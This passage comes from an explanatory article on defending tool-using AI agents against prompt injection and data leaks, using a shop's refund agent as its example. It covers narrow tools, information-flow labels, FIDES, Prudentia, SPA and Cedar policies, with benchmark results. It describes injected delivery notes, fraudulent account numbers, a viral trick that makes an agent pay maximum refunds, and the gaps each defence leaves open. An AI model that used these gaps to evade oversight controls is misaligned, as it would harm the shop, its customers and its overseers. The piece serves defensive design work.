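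Sistla and colleagues tested one policy on two benchmarks for coding agents. Among runs that Tether could fully trace, it stopped every attack and wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one benchmark and 5.0% on the other. The perfect score excludes attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as a harmful change to a program's meaning, and runs that depend on systems Tether can't trace, including databases. Tether can block a database query outright but can't follow the data inside it, so it wouldn't make `run_query` safe.

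### Splitting a broad tool into narrow ones

The shop can replace `run_query` with tools that each do one job and take typed inputs:

| Tool | Rule that a policy can check |
|---|---|
| `look_up_customer(customerId)` | The customer is the one on the ticket |
| `list_orders(customerId, limit)` | The same, with at most 20 orders |
| `set_delivery_slot(orderId, slot)` | The slot is "morning" or "afternoon" |

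The validator can check the type of each input, and the solver can prove facts about the permitted values. Neither was possible when the whole request was one piece of text.

A permitted call can still do harm if the tool's code is unsafe. If `look_up_customer` pasted its input into an SQL query, a permitted call could run harmful SQL. In Agenra, the research system by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues that uses up permissions, each tool declares its effects, such as sending a message to the address in `recipient`, and the system rejects calls with undeclared inputs. The design depends on the explicit assumption that each tool does only what it declares.

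Narrow tools are less flexible. If Ben asks which northern customers have had two late parcels since August, a model with `run_query` can write the query itself. With the three tools above, the shop would need a programmer to add a fourth, and perhaps a fifth for Ben's next question. This is acceptable for a service desk whose questions repeat. A coding agent can't work this way, because its job includes running programs that nobody has written yet.

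### Following data from one call to the next

Narrow tools don't control what the agent does with the results. The shop may let the agent read Maria's complaint and email the courier, but not want the courier to see the complaint. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it to someone else. A content filter might miss the leak, since an ordinary complaint may contain no phone number or password.

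Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and carrying them along as the data moves. One label can record secrecy and another trust:

| Data | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's returns policy | Public | Trusted |
| Maria's order, with a stranger's delivery note | Secret | Untrusted |
| A reply that the model drafts from both | Secret | Untrusted |

The reply takes the more restrictive value from each column. For data `z` derived from `x` and `y`, the rule is:

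`label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)`

The join, `⊔`, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both labels it combines. The shop could require trusted data for any refund and public data for any email to an outsider. The reply above would then fail both tests, so the agent couldn't send it to the courier or let it trigger a refund.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer secrecy label that lists who may read the data. If Maria, Ben and the courier may read Maria's address, but only Maria and Ben may read her complaint, then only Maria and Ben may read a text based on both. An email may be sent if every recipient is on the list.

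Nobody can reliably tell which inputs influenced a model's output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, but then a model that reads one untrusted delivery note can't issue any refunds for the rest of the conversation.

### Hiding untrusted data from the model

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft designed an agent called FIDES to avoid this. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then tell a tool to forward `#note_0` to Ben without seeing the note's text.

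If the main model needs information from the note, it can query a second, isolated model that has no tools. The isolated model might be limited to a yes-or-no answer to a question such as "Does the note mention damage?" A fraudster can still influence that answer, but a single yes or no can't carry new instructions. FIDES can include the answer's type in its security label, so a policy could allow an untrusted yes-or-no value where it would block untrusted text. The main model can also read the note in full, but the stricter rules then apply to its later calls.

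The researchers tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark. With GPT-4o and no label checks, they counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and 21 on FIDES. With the checks on, neither agent allowed any. The checks made the agents finish fewer tasks even when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
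| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The zero needs qualification. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real shop wouldn't have a list of the fields attacks use. They also excluded attacks that only altered text, such as corrupting a summary, because these broke no data-flow rule. FIDES also doesn't stop information from leaking through the agent's choice of actions. If the agent emails the courier only when a customer has complained, the courier learns of the complaint just by receiving the email.

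FIDES also assumes that whatever the user types is trustworthy. In the shop, the user is a customer, who may be lying to get a refund. To guard against this, the shop would have to label customers' messages as untrusted, and many ordinary refund requests would then fail the check.

### The price of stricter checks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

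Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if a fraudster has added an eleventh job and the person overlooks it, the endorsement covers that job too. Prudentia has no equivalent for secrecy, which would be a blanket permission to disclose, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

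A newer and stricter system, *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), has the model write a complete plan before any tool runs. SPA tracks the labels through the plan, rejects the plan if any step breaks a rule, and never shows the tools' results to the planning model. It also keeps labels on data that it stores for later requests. For example, if the agent saves an invoice containing a fraudster's account number on Monday and the user asks it to pay that invoice on Tuesday, SPA still treats the number as untrusted. The number can cause harm even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction.

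On AgentDojo, SPA's label checks reduced attack success to zero but also lowered task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version with several connected requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the drop in completion to legitimate tasks that depend on outside data. Paying an honest invoice, for example, requires using an account number that came from outside.

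### Passing labels to Cedar

Cedar can compare labels but can't produce them. Information-flow control needs a record of each piece of data, rules for how every tool and model changes the labels, and storage that lasts between calls. Dogwood has a history of calls, so it could forbid emails to outsiders after the agent has opened a customer's record, but it couldn't tell whether a particular email contains anything from that record. Sistla and colleagues note that a policy over an event history has to reconstruct each flow and can do so only through a fixed number of copies, whereas a label follows the data through any number.

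If other software tracks the labels, it can send them to Cedar as attributes. The shop could write:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"sendEmail", resource)
when {
    context.bodyReaders.contains(context.recipient)
};
```

Here `bodyReaders` is the set of addresses whose owners may read everything that went into the email. The test belongs in the permit because a missing label then causes a refusal instead of disabling a safeguard. If this is the only email permit, the solver can prove that no email goes to anyone outside the set. The proof relies on the software supplying the correct value, as it does with a count of earlier refunds.

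Looking up labels outside the policy is workable. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes an authorization system for MCP tools that keeps labels in a separate store and updates the store after each call. This is harder in AgentCore because, according to its documentation, ordinary policies can use only the tool call's own inputs. The shop would have to declare an extra input on each tool and have an interceptor fill it in.

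A gateway also has access only to the calls and their results. It can't determine which results the model used, so it would have to assume that each call depends on everything the agent has read so far. FIDES can be more precise because it runs inside the agent and controls the model's input.

Labels also tend to accumulate. *ActPlane* (2026) tracks them across files, processes and network connections, adding labels but never removing them. This is safe, but a long session could end with nearly everything labeled secret and untrusted. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), deciding when a system may safely relax a label is still an open problem.

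Labels don't replace ordinary permissions. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues observe that the agent can still send a public summary to the wrong person, or send it twice. Changing a label also doesn't remove a secret. If a tool that should delete private details misses one, its output is still labeled "public".

### Permitted actions taken for poor reasons

An action can pass every check described so far and still be a mistake. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues saw FIDES change the password because one payment was large, without reading the payment's description. The description was untrusted, so FIDES had hidden it in a variable. Since the agent never opened the variable, the conversation stayed trusted and the policy allowed the change. If the agent had read the description before deciding, the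 policy would have blocked the change.

An angry message from Maria could similarly lead the shop's agent to refund a kettle she had dropped. The agent could also refuse a refund she deserves, because a permit allows a refund but can't make the agent issue one.

Defenders of permissions reply that permissions are meant to limit damage, not to ensure good decisions. AWS describes its policies as a "safety envelope" within which the agent can operate freely. The strength of this argument depends on how much the policies permit.

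| Tool | Loose policy | Tight policy | Harm still possible under the tight policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Under 500 dollars | At most 100 dollars, for the customer's own recent order, and 5,000 dollars a day across the shop | Paying for a kettle the customer dropped |
| Discount | At least 50 items | Also requires platinum status and excludes limited editions | Rewarding an order that the customer would have placed anyway |
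| Lookup | Any customer | The customer on the ticket | Misreading the record |
| Email | Any address | That customer's address | Making a false promise |

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day. On an ordinary day, it pays 60 refunds averaging 70 dollars, and five of them are undeserved. Then people online start sharing a trick that makes the agent pay the largest refund it can in every conversation. Under the loose policy, one 499-dollar refund per conversation costs the shop 499,000 dollars in a day, and repeated refunds would cost more. Under the tight policy, the shop loses at most 5,000 dollars, as long as the refund service tracks the daily total correctly. These figures are invented, but they show how a tight policy can limit the damage in a disaster.

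The tight policy is less effective against everyday mistakes. The five undeserved refunds cost 350 dollars a day under either policy, because each is small and the day's total of 4,200 dollars stays below the cap. Over 15 days, they cost more than the worst single day the tight policy allows. Lowering the limit to 50 dollars would stop some of them, but would also send many deserved refunds to staff. The cap can also hurt honest customers, who have to wait until the next day if a fraudster uses it up in the morning.

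The shop can turn some of these judgments into facts that a policy can check. For example, it could require the warehouse to record that the kettle has come back before the agent may refund it. Someone would still need to look at the kettle to judge whether Maria dropped it.

Limits on amounts and numbers also work better for refunds than for emails. The shop can absorb one mistaken 80-dollar refund, but a single email to Maria that includes Tom's address may put him in danger. The tight policy on lookups prevents this only if the agent hasn't seen Tom's address elsewhere, such as in a note on Maria's own order.
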